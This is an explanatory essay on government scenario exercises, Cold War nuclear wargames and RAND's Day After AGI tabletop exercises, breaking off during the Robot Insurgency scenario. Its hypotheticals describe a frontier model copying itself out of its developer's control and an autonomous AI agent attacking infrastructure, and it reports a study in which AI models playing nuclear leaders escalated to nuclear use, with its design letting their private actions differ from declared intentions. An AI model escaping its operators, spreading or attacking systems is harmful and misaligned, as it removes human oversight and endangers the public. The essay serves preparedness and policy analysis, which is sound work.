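# Government scenario exercises on advanced AI, and the argument for controlling AI as nuclear technology was controlled in the Cold War

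## What a scenario exercise is, and what nuclear control consisted of

In a scenario exercise, organisers invent a crisis, assign people the roles of ministers, generals or company executives, and record what they say they would do. The modern practice began in the Prussian army in the 1820s. Governments now hold such exercises, some classified, on crises that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

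Many officials also make the nuclear-control analogy, arguing that states should govern AI by the means they used for nuclear technology in the Cold War. Scenario exercises are relevant to this analogy in two ways. Cold War governments used them to work out nuclear policy, and an exercise on AI shows which nuclear-style measures officials choose under pressure.

People use terms loosely in both subjects, which causes confusion. "Wargame" can mean a two-hour conversation or a contest between teams in separate rooms. "Control it like nuclear weapons" might mean nationalising a company or setting up a hotline between governments.

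### The vocabulary of advanced AI

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Stealing a model therefore means copying a file, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there.

Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the scientific evidence, found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

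A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a frontier model of two years ago is probably no longer one.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the same safety report, as described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run tens of thousands of chips side by side.

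Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, but people disagree about which tasks count and whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert. Anyone who writes an exercise about AGI has to choose a definition first, at least for that exercise.

### One crisis, five kinds of exercise

Suppose that on Monday morning a US company tells the White House that copies of its newest frontier model are running in foreign data centres that the company neither owns nor rents. By noon an unknown attacker is probing the control software of a regional electricity grid. A foreign intelligence service may have stolen the model's weights and be using it as a tool, or the model may have copied itself out and be acting on its own. The second case would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators'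 intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Telling these cases apart requires attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out an attack.

There are several ways to rehearse that Monday. They differ in whether there is an opponent, whether the players' decisions change the course of events, and whether real forces or systems are involved. These distinctions come from Peter Perla's definition of a wargame in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which the Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* page reproduces. Perla defined a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no activity by actual forces, and in which events and the decisions of players on opposing sides affect each other.

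In scenario planning, analysts write several versions of the future, such as one in which a state steals an AI model's weights and one in which the model escapes, and look for preparations that would help in each. This requires no players and no decisions under time pressure.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play officials facing an invented crisis and say what they would do. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, describes a facilitator presenting an event at a simulated time and players applying what they know to a list of problems. The group may or may not reach a resolution. For the Monday crisis, the players would probably play the Principals Committee, the US cabinet-level national security meeting chaired by the National Security Advisor. Many exercises simulate this committee, including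 the Day After AGI exercises of RAND, a US research organisation.

The facilitator gives the players the facts as of Monday and an hour to settle questions such as whether to tell the governments that host the data centres, and whether they can order a private company to switch its model off everywhere. Each stage of the exercise, called a turn, brings new information and a new set of decisions. In the second turn, the players learn that the grid has failed in two states. In a fully scripted exercise, the organisers write this weeks in advance, so the grid fails whatever the players chose in the first turn.

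In a seminar game the experts also argue around a table, but what they decide has effects. If they told the grid operator on the first turn to disconnect its control rooms from the internet, the umpire may rule that the attack came to nothing, and the second turn starts somewhere else. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) draws the border here, with the help of a remark by Rex Brynen of McGill University: a structured discussion of a scenario is no seminar game if it lacks cause and effect between moves, adversarial play and consequences over time. (The "seminar" in FEMA's doctrine is something else again, mostly a series of presentations.)

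A wargame is an exercise in which players' decisions, usually those of opposing sides, change what happens next. William McCarty Little, who helped to bring wargaming to the US Naval War College, said in 1912 that its power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". To become a wargame, the Monday crisis would need a second room, with a team playing the foreign government, and perhaps another person playing the AI. Suppose the US team orders a cyberattack to shut down the foreign data centres. The other team may have stolen the weights and already moved them, or it may have stolen nothing and see the US operation as an unprovoked attack on its territory. Either development would come from the players' decisions rather than the organisers' script.

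Somebody has to decide whether the shutdown works, a task wargamers call adjudication. The *Handbook* describes methods ranging from rigid adjudication, in which the organisers fix rules and data beforehand, to free adjudication, in which umpires use their professional judgement. Armies have long records of how far a battalion marches in a day, but nobody has comparable records for a frontier model operating outside human control. The umpires of an AI wargame therefore have to rely a great deal on judgement, and their own opinion of what AI can do influences the outcome.

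In an operational drill, staff carry out their tasks on real systems. In FEMA's doctrine, the smallest version tests a single function, usually inside one organisation, and the largest is a full-scale exercise in which several agencies move people and equipment in real time. If the Monday scenario were rehearsed this way, the company's engineers would disconnect a live cluster of chips from the network and time themselves, while the grid operator's staff switched to manual control. Participants would make some choices, but in the larger exercises controllers use a list of scripted events to steer them.

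| Form | Opponent? | Do decisions change events? | Real forces or systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | No | No | No |
| Tabletop exercise | Sometimes, with limited freedom | Little or not at all | No |
| Seminar game | Often | Yes | No |
| Wargame | Yes, on the stricter definitions | Yes | No |
| Operational drill | Sometimes, in military manoeuvres | Within a script | Yes |

Actual usage is less consistent than the table. The *Handbook* counts the seminar game as one type of wargame. It also calls the US Navy's fleet exercises between the world wars "live wargames", although wargames are not supposed to use real forces. By 2007 Perla's definition no longer required opposing sides, so one person could play against a computer, or several players could belong to a coalition whose members want different things. The Naval Postgraduate School points out that the 2007 wording would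 also cover a command post exercise, in which a real headquarters staff directs simulated troops. FEMA's "game" need not have competing teams, and its organisers may script the consequences in advance.

In *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?*, Phillip Pournelle, a wargame designer who spent 26 years in the US Navy, says that the distinction between a wargame and a tabletop exercise matters. He complains that people at the Department of Defense hold a conversation, call it a wargame, and then claim to be better prepared. He calls the tabletop exercise a "wargame-like activity". It is good for finding out who has the authority to do what, which would be very useful on the invented Monday, since it is far from obvious who may order a private company to shut down its model. But it cannot show whether the shutdown would succeed. Some tabletop exercises, including ones at RAND and on the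 Pentagon's Joint Staff, do include an adversary player, but Pournelle objects that this player is in the minority and lacks the home side's freedom of action.

Pournelle is probably right about the label, though he is stricter about opponents than Perla came to be. The definitions agree on decisions and consequences. *Defense Analysis* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes wargames as representations of conflict whose players make decisions and respond to the consequences, and the Joint Staff's wording is much the same. So whatever its organisers call an exercise, the most useful thing to find out is whether a different decision on the first turn would have changed the second.

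The opponent is harder to identify in an exercise about AI than in one about tanks. If a foreign intelligence service has stolen the model, that service is the obvious opponent for someone to play. But if the model has escaped, the exercise has an opponent only if the organisers assign someone to play the model, and that person has to guess at its goals.

Outsiders mostly learn about an exercise from its after-action report, which describes what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it. FEMA lists such a report among the products of every type of exercise, from seminars to full-scale exercises. The organisers' conclusions can depart considerably from what the players did.

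### AI as the subject and AI as the player

In an exercise about advanced AI, people play the roles and AI is part of the scenario. A growing literature covers a different kind of wargame, in which AI models are the players and the crisis may have nothing to do with AI. The two are easy to confuse because headlines about both contain the words "AI wargame".

The best-known recent exercise with models as players is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models of 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn both sides moved at once, and each declared an intention in public and chose an action in private, which could differ from the declared one. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, and no model took any of the eight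 options for giving ground, according to *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), the AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis, and used nuclear weapons only after the designers gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they do not claim to know which difference between the two studies mattered. US agencies want tools of this kind. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory has built one called GenWar, in which a chatbot turns plain English into inputs for an existing military simulation, and another called SAGE, in which chatbots can take some or all of the seats in a simulated National Security Council.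 In August 2025 parts of the defence and energy departments and of the intelligence community were asking for versions that run on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*. Games like these are evidence about the models and the instructions they received, but poor evidence of what a real cabinet would do in the same scenario.

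### The instruments of nuclear control

Cold War governments had no single method of nuclear control. They used or proposed at least seven:

- State ownership and secrecy: a government owns the uranium, the plutonium and the plants that make them usable in weapons, and it punishes people who disclose how the weapons work.
- Export denial: countries that make the key materials and machinery refuse to sell them to countries that might build a bomb.
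- International ownership: a world body holds the dangerous materials and plants in place of any state, as the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which never took effect.
- Inspection: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks by accounting and visits that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, a system known as safeguards.
- Arms limits: rivals agree on how many weapons, or which types, each may have.
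- Deterrence: a state refrains from attacking because it expects ruinous retaliation.
- Crisis communication: rival leaders keep a direct channel open, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack.

Some related terms recur in writing on AI. Verification is any way for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it, and safeguards are one form of it. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lets rivals observe or talk to each other so that accidents do not escalate, such as a hotline. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

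"Control AI like nuclear weapons" can mean any of the seven. An official who says it on the invented Monday might want the government to take over the company, stop selling chips abroad, threaten whoever has the weights, or pick up the telephone and ask. Some of these policies conflict. For example, secrecy laws hide the plants and records that an inspector needs to see, and a state that has handed its dangerous facilities to a world body can no longer retaliate on its own.

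They also depend on different conditions. A government can nationalise a company at home without asking any other government. Export denial fails if another supplier is willing to sell. Inspection requires the inspected country to let inspectors in, and there must be something for them to count. For AI, chips would be far easier to count than copies of a file. Deterrence does not require a treaty, but a threat to retaliate depends on knowing who is responsible, and on Monday afternoon the players still do not know whether they are dealing with a foreign government or with the model itself.

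## How Cold War governments learned from nuclear exercises

No two governments have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so the officials who planned for such a war in the 1950s had no records to learn from. Umpires of AI wargames have much the same problem now. Cold War officials partly filled the gap with exercises, which they used to find holes in their procedures, to give leaders some experience of a nuclear crisis before a real one, and to try out plans. An exercise can serve the first two purposes well and still be a poor test of a plan.

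### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND, whose main client was then the US Air Force, each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archive, compares them. The mathematicians wanted a scientific instrument with fixed rules. Their players managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and moved chips and pegs on boards that everyone could see. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. Under one line of it, the target lost half its capital and 30 per cent each of its population and forces. Players used the bomb freely. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and then a third player, who ran an invented Middle East, occupied them both.

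RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made a rival game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and several Western European countries, and could do anything the real government might plausibly do. They gave their moves in secret to referees, who decided how much the other side found out and sometimes leaked false information. A separate committee called Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, riots and the deaths of important people. Three senior State Department diplomats joined the last round, which occupied its 13 players for nearly all of April 1956.

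Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as anyone once they had to decide. Davison later ran a version of the game at MIT. A student there who was a staunch Democrat played the United States, and said afterwards that he sympathised for the first time in his life with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

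*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the different outcomes to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their choices. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their rules, the players' expertise and whether a referee could reject a move. The article acknowledges that nobody is certain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use the bomb. The comparison does show that two groups in the same building, working on the same conflict, could get opposite results, so a report that a game "went nuclear" is hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

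The slower game was also better at finding gaps. Its Soviet team chose a peaceful foreign policy while modernising its forces, and the NATO players began to doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe. They worked out the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies. The organisers judged this one of the exercise's most useful results.

This was the version that other institutions adopted. Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, took it up at MIT in 1958 and ran a game about the collapse of the Polish government. The State Department considered using it to train diplomats, and the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency was running such games by the early 1960s. Usually, a red team played the adversary, a blue team played the United States, and a control group received both teams' written moves and decided what happened next. RAND itself later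 devised the Day After exercises.

### Berlin, 1961

The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961. On 22 August Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, proposed that RAND prepare a weekend game on the crisis for officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) listed possible players including McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor; Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state; and Henry Kissinger. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, suggested the game, having helped to develop the method at MIT and Harvard the year before. Nitze thought misinterpretations inside or outside the government would be very damaging, so he wanted the game kept quiet and gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

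The red and blue teams had four players each. At each session, each team wrote a strategy setting out what it would do at once, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond to each possibility. This let the control group run the two strategies against each other and carry the story forward without going back to the players at every step. The control group added the actions of other countries and "acts of God", then gave each team a separate account of the new situation, since each side's intelligence would differ. After four sessions, the teams read each other's papers. Red, blue and control each wrote an assessment of the likely outcome, and then everyone met to discuss it.

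Nitze proposed the game as a way to explore what each side could do, as opposed to what it would do. He wrote that it could neither predict outcomes nor test policies, because it contained too many arbitrary elements and a single run could not prove much. Players were to agree beforehand not to take the course of events too seriously. The benefit was practice in difficult skills, above all reading an enemy's intentions from its movements and conveying one's own in the same way. These skills mattered a good deal to governments that had no hotline until 1963.

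The Hoover Institution archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* dates the first game to 8–11 September and a second, at Camp David, to 29 September–1 October. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, describes one game in *Revitalizing History*, held at Camp David less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up. Her account may combine the two. She says that the game involved some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, that the crisis ended close to where it had begun, and that both sides thought they had won. If both sides believe they have won, each may expect the same tactics to work again, although Schneider does not say whether anyone drew that lesson.

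Schneider says that players applied what they had learned directly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Some testimony supports this. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official on Nitze's list, remarked during the crisis that it showed how realistic Schelling's games were. But McNaughton seems to have had more recent games in mind, and neither he nor Schneider identifies a decision during the crisis that would have been different without the games.

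The practical lessons are easier to believe because they are specific. A veteran of the early-1960s games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the speed of a response often mattered more than its size. If a platoon could not reach the scene within 24 hours, the Americans would need a company, and if the company took more than 72 hours, they would need a still larger force. Another game, with French, British, German and American players, tested an agreement that divided a crisis into three stages, with decisions settled in advance for each. After two and a half days, the players all agreed that they had stopped arguing about what to do next and were arguing instead about which stage they were in. The game revealed this flaw in the plan without a real crisis. Governments that intend to act once an AI model crosses an agreed threshold could well have the same argument about whether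 a model has crossed it.

### The Vietnam games and the officials who dismissed them

The SIGMA games are the standard example of a government failing to act on its own exercise. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the series from 1962 to 1967 to explore what would happen if the United States deepened its involvement in Vietnam. One game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players and two moves, according to the archive record of the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* records that an aide proposed mid-September for the next game and that Bundy agreed to take part. Other players in the series included General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Curtis LeMay of the air force.

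Schneider and Ganz (2024) found in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the Vietnam wargames produced remarkably consistent results although the scenarios, rules and players changed. The blue team, playing the United States, repeatedly failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The director of a 1964 game concluded that the North could probably absorb any punishment the South could then deliver by air and commando raids, and go on applying pressure. In 1962 the red team had explained that it meant to win even if that took years, whereas blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. The control team warned repeatedly that American public opinion would limit what Washington could do. Robert H. Johnson, a former State Department official who led a study of the options before the United States escalated, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) about a game with the same pattern.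 In that game, Hanoi sent more troops south, and play ended with the Americans still bombing while the situation in South Vietnam grew worse than ever.

According to an account of a 2024 event at the Hoover Institution, the games also predicted a commitment of 500,000 troops and the dates on which the bombing began and the Marines landed at Da Nang. The dates are the least impressive of these predictions, since a control group has to assign a date to every event. At the same event, Schneider advised against judging a game by whether it predicted the future correctly.

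Some players changed their minds. CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why they were considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had shown that they did not work. LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, dismissed the games as biased. One complaint was that the games underrated air power, and McNamara thought they gave human emotion too much weight relative to calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

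The critics of SIGMA I-64 were partly right. The game used free adjudication, so the bombing failed because umpires judged that it would, and an official who thought bombing was more effective had no particular reason to defer to them. But the result stayed the same when the players and rules changed, which should have troubled that official, even though one staff ran all the games. Leaders could also believe the warning and go to war anyway. Mark Moyar, a historian at the Hoover Institution event, argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought communism spreading across Asia would be much worse. Johnson could learn something from a wargame about how bad a war in Vietnam would be, but little about whether communism would spread if South Vietnam fell.

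### How often senior players used nuclear weapons

Schelling and his colleagues expected that they could easily design a crisis that would go nuclear. The participant who spoke to WGBH recalled that the organisers of his first game wanted to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, because they assumed a war would escalate there very quickly. Over many games, almost nothing happened at that headquarters. Control teams fed both sides misinformation to provoke them, but it rarely worked. He thought the people who reach high office in the United States are cautious even in games, and that they expected the Soviets to be cautious too.

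*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in two of them. The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the policymakers playing it still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack.

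Pauly then looked at the reasons players gave. Fear of retaliation or escalation came up in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Ethical arguments appeared in three, and concern about setting a precedent in one. He infers that officials held back mainly because of the consequences they expected, and that an explicit moral taboo had little influence. Senior players were more reluctant than others, including undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

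Ludvik accepts the broad finding but considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. He also complains that Pauly says too little about the scenarios. Pauly identifies the first game only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops in that game were suppressing an uprising while NATO watched, as in Hungary in 1956, it is unsurprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. So "two in 26" is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real crisis would have led to nuclear use.

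The inference about morality is weaker than the count. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* points out that defence experts of the period rarely used moral language, so someone horrified by the idea of a nuclear strike might well have defended his restraint on practical grounds. We can't tell from the written record whether he felt that horror or simply thought the strike wouldn't work. The games clearly affected people, since about two-thirds of 77 participants in the MIT games reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement.

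### Proud Prophet and the war plans

By the 1980s, exercises involved the president himself. On 26 February 1982, Ronald Reagan received his first full briefing on the US plan for nuclear war, just before an exercise called Ivy League 82. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, based on a declassified outline of the briefing, shows that the targets would include the offices and bomb shelters of Soviet leaders. A leader learns from this kind of exercise what he would be authorising, even if it proves little about the plan.

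Proud Prophet, a real-time exercise designed by Schelling, began on 20 June 1983 and was meant to test the plans. Advisers were then promoting several strategies that the United States could not pursue together, including a demonstration nuclear strike, a limited nuclear war and an attack on the Soviet leadership.

In the retelling in *Nuclear War Games* (2024), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the players deliberately spared the continental United States and European Russia. Even so, casualties had passed those of the Second World War while most of the fighting was still "tactical". Neither side would surrender, and the players had grown genuinely angry. In the usual telling, the result horrified officials, who then dropped the idea of limited nuclear war from American planning.

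The claim that one game, Proud Prophet, changed American strategy rests for now on recollection, and the declassified record gives it little support. A reader cannot confirm the course of the escalation from the released report, let alone trace a change in the war plans to the game. Establishing the claim would require a plan that changed after June 1983 and a document in which somebody gives Proud Prophet as the reason. Reagan's own views are a rival explanation. The National Security Archive describes him as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War, and he had seen the war plan 16 months before the game. Proud Prophet may well have strengthened a conviction he already held.

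The escalation in Proud Prophet does not necessarily contradict Pauly's finding. Proud Prophet was designed to examine strategies in which someone uses nuclear weapons, while most of the games Pauly studied, which end in 1972, let players decide whether the weapons were of any use.

### Exercises that looked like attacks

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the after-action reports published by the National Security Archive, it ran from 7 to 11 November 1983 and stopped after a simulated nuclear strike on the last morning. The exercise produced no player decisions about the course of the war to study, because NATO's supreme commander had decided beforehand to reduce the level of the simulated nuclear exchange.

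The exercise was risky because outsiders could observe it without knowing the script. The US Strategic Air Command's report raised concerns about "slips of the tongue", in which staff referred to B-52 flights as "strikes" over communications that Soviet eavesdroppers might hear. Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during the exercise. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, but left uncertain how deep that fear went.

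Historians disagree sharply about how dangerous this was. The CIA played down the danger in a 1984 review. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, wrote in a top-secret 1990 report that Washington may have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years fighting for its release, said the report showed the war scare was real. Critics have called the whole debate "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

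The critics are right about some of the research. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013), a post on the Archive's own blog, found that the accounts on which modern histories relied did not even have the correct dates. The board's "may have" is also much weaker than the Archive's announcement. There seems to be good evidence that Soviet forces raised their readiness and that some officials were alarmed. It is much less clear that the leadership believed an attack was coming and came close to striking first. A prudent general staff might order the same readiness measures whether an attack was likely or only remotely possible. Even the milder reading gives exercise organisers reason for concern, because NATO had practised for nuclear war in a way that led some of its opponents to wonder whether it was starting one.

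On 9 November 1979 the United States briefly mistook a recorded exercise scenario for a real missile attack. The recording had accidentally been sent beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the continent, and air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to a US diplomatic account of the time, reported by Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes, the aircraft returned, none of them carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert. The US government had some reason to emphasise the safeguards, since its own warning system had just failed, but the incident went no further because somebody checked the warning against other evidence.

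Armed forces have begun to use AI to write and analyse exercises, which creates new ways for a fictional attack to lose the label marking it as part of an exercise. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The officer who receives them sees three reports that agree, all derived from the same invented strike. The article proposes that exercise directors deliberately remove a label and see how far the false report travels before anyone stops it.

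## How the Day After AGI exercises work and what their players decided

RAND kept designing nuclear crisis exercises after the Cold War ended. In the early 1990s it created a type called "The Day After..." for the US Air Force, to explore what American strategy should be as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. RAND now uses an adapted version for crises that AGI might cause. These Day After AGI exercises, run on RAND's Infinite Potential platform, are the best-documented series of exercises on advanced AI.

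### The Day After method

The original exercises gave teams a scenario in which someone used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country, and asked them to work out a response. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on four series with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and Washington's research institutes. One series dealt with the former Soviet Union after Moscow had lost control of part of its arsenal. The other three covered a nuclear-armed power's challenge to US forces in the Middle East, an enemy's nuclear attack on South Korea, and a war between two newly nuclear states in South Asia. Each series ended with a report setting out the options for a hypothetical president.

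The players' willingness to intervene depended on what the United States stood to lose. In the Soviet and South Asian scenarios, most of them leaned, unhappily, towards staying out. In the Middle Eastern and Korean scenarios, the dominant opinion favoured fighting, preferably without nuclear weapons. Many players thought a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the United States safer on balance. They wanted a highly reliable conventional way to limit the damage from a small enemy arsenal, though Millot and colleagues were not sure this was feasible. The study aimed only to survey what policy people in Washington thought and which strategies they would consider, so it is better evidence about their opinions than about how a war in Korea would go.

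The Pentagon then applied the method to attacks on computer networks, known at the time as information warfare. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) names the client as the assistant secretary of defence responsible for command, communications and intelligence. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995, with senior national security officials and people from telecommunications and computer companies. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around the year 2000, centred on a threat to Saudi Arabia. The players quickly turned their attention from the Gulf to the United States, because an attacker could reach American pipelines and power grids over a network as easily as it could reach a headquarters in the region.

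Attribution was already a problem in these exercises, because a network failure might have been caused by Iran, a criminal, a bored hacker or an ordinary fault. The players disagreed about whether to combine domestic police work with foreign intelligence to find the cause. They broadly agreed that shutting down an entire infrastructure would be a poor defence, and some doubted that the government could do it during a crisis. They liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a combination of systems, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country functioning under attack, but were unsure how to create one. They also wanted the president's office to take charge of the problem.

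Molander and colleagues found that the more time they spent on information warfare, the more hard problems without solutions they saw. The players' views moved in the same direction during the exercise. They may have been learning, but a few hours of playing through an alarming scenario could have the same effect on people who had learned nothing.

### Why RAND applied it to AGI, and how a session runs

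Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the AGI series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. AGI could greatly affect economic growth and military power, but nobody knows how. Smith and colleagues therefore expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents that force a response, rather than through plans made in advance. Nuclear policy sometimes developed this way. For example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up the year after the Cuban missile crisis. If Smith and colleagues are right, the government can prepare by writing contingency plans and acquiring the means to carry them out, and an exercise can help it work out which plans and means it would need.

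A session lasts two hours and its 10 to 16 players do not have to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. In most of the published scenarios, the players act as the Principals Committee and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, because AI is improving quickly and RAND wanted to explore what could go wrong soon. Players assume that technology, politics and infrastructure weaknesses will be much as they are now, except where the scenario changes them.

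On the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and they can ask questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, the courses of action their imaginary staffs have drafted, and the likely consequences. They finish by making a recommendation to the president. By the second turn the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the same steps. Afterwards the facilitator asks them to judge their first-turn decisions with hindsight. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

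RAND calls these sessions both exercises and games, but the organisers write both turns beforehand, which makes them tabletop exercises.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts sort the notes into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended, capabilities are things the players wished the government had, and playbooks are plans they wished somebody had already written. In a cyberattack, for example, "who did this?" is a key issue, a laboratory that can trace the attacking software is a capability, and a procedure for bringing in other governments is a playbook. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implied, so some entries in the after-action reports are RAND's inferences, which players may not have stated.

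Rich Girven of RAND said that by October 2025 the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, and that the purpose was preparedness, not prediction. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a session. By August 2026 RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page referred to "hundreds of immersive simulations". *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes tabletop exercises that RAND has also held in Europe.

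The Air Force and the Pentagon paid for the exercises of the 1990s, but RAND started the AGI series on its own initiative. It paid for the Robot Insurgency work out of its operating income and gifts. The philanthropic donors it names are Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have for years funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Donors' interests can still affect which questions a research centre has the money to study.

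### Robot Insurgency, turn one: who did it?

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. In the scenario, the players meet in late 2025 or early 2026, after a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

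All four groups discussed the likely culprit, and what they wanted to do depended on the answer:

- If China had done it, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response, which would also forestall any Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

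The United States could not confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. A government rushing forces towards the Taiwan Strait will struggle to persuade Beijing to coordinate emergency measures on both countries' networks. Acting on a wrong guess about the culprit would also be hard to undo a week later. If the committee mobilises against China and the culprit is an AI agent, it has alienated the partner it most needs while the agent goes on spreading. If it turns to China for help and China launched the attack, it has shown the attacker how much American investigators know.

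Not knowing who was responsible gave the players a reason to hold back, but waiting for better evidence was also unattractive because they worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

This is why players in every run suggested that the government invest in ways to quickly analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks. They wanted to know where the agents came from or who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Investigators might trace an agent to a Chinese company and still not know whether anyone in Beijing had ordered the attack.

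The players also looked for "no-regret" options, which they could take whoever was responsible. They listed three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems; isolating data centres that might be compromised; and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. The second could still cause regret, because isolating a data centre that turned out not to be compromised would harm everyone who depends on it. The players themselves asked for estimates of the economic and social damage that emergency measures would do.

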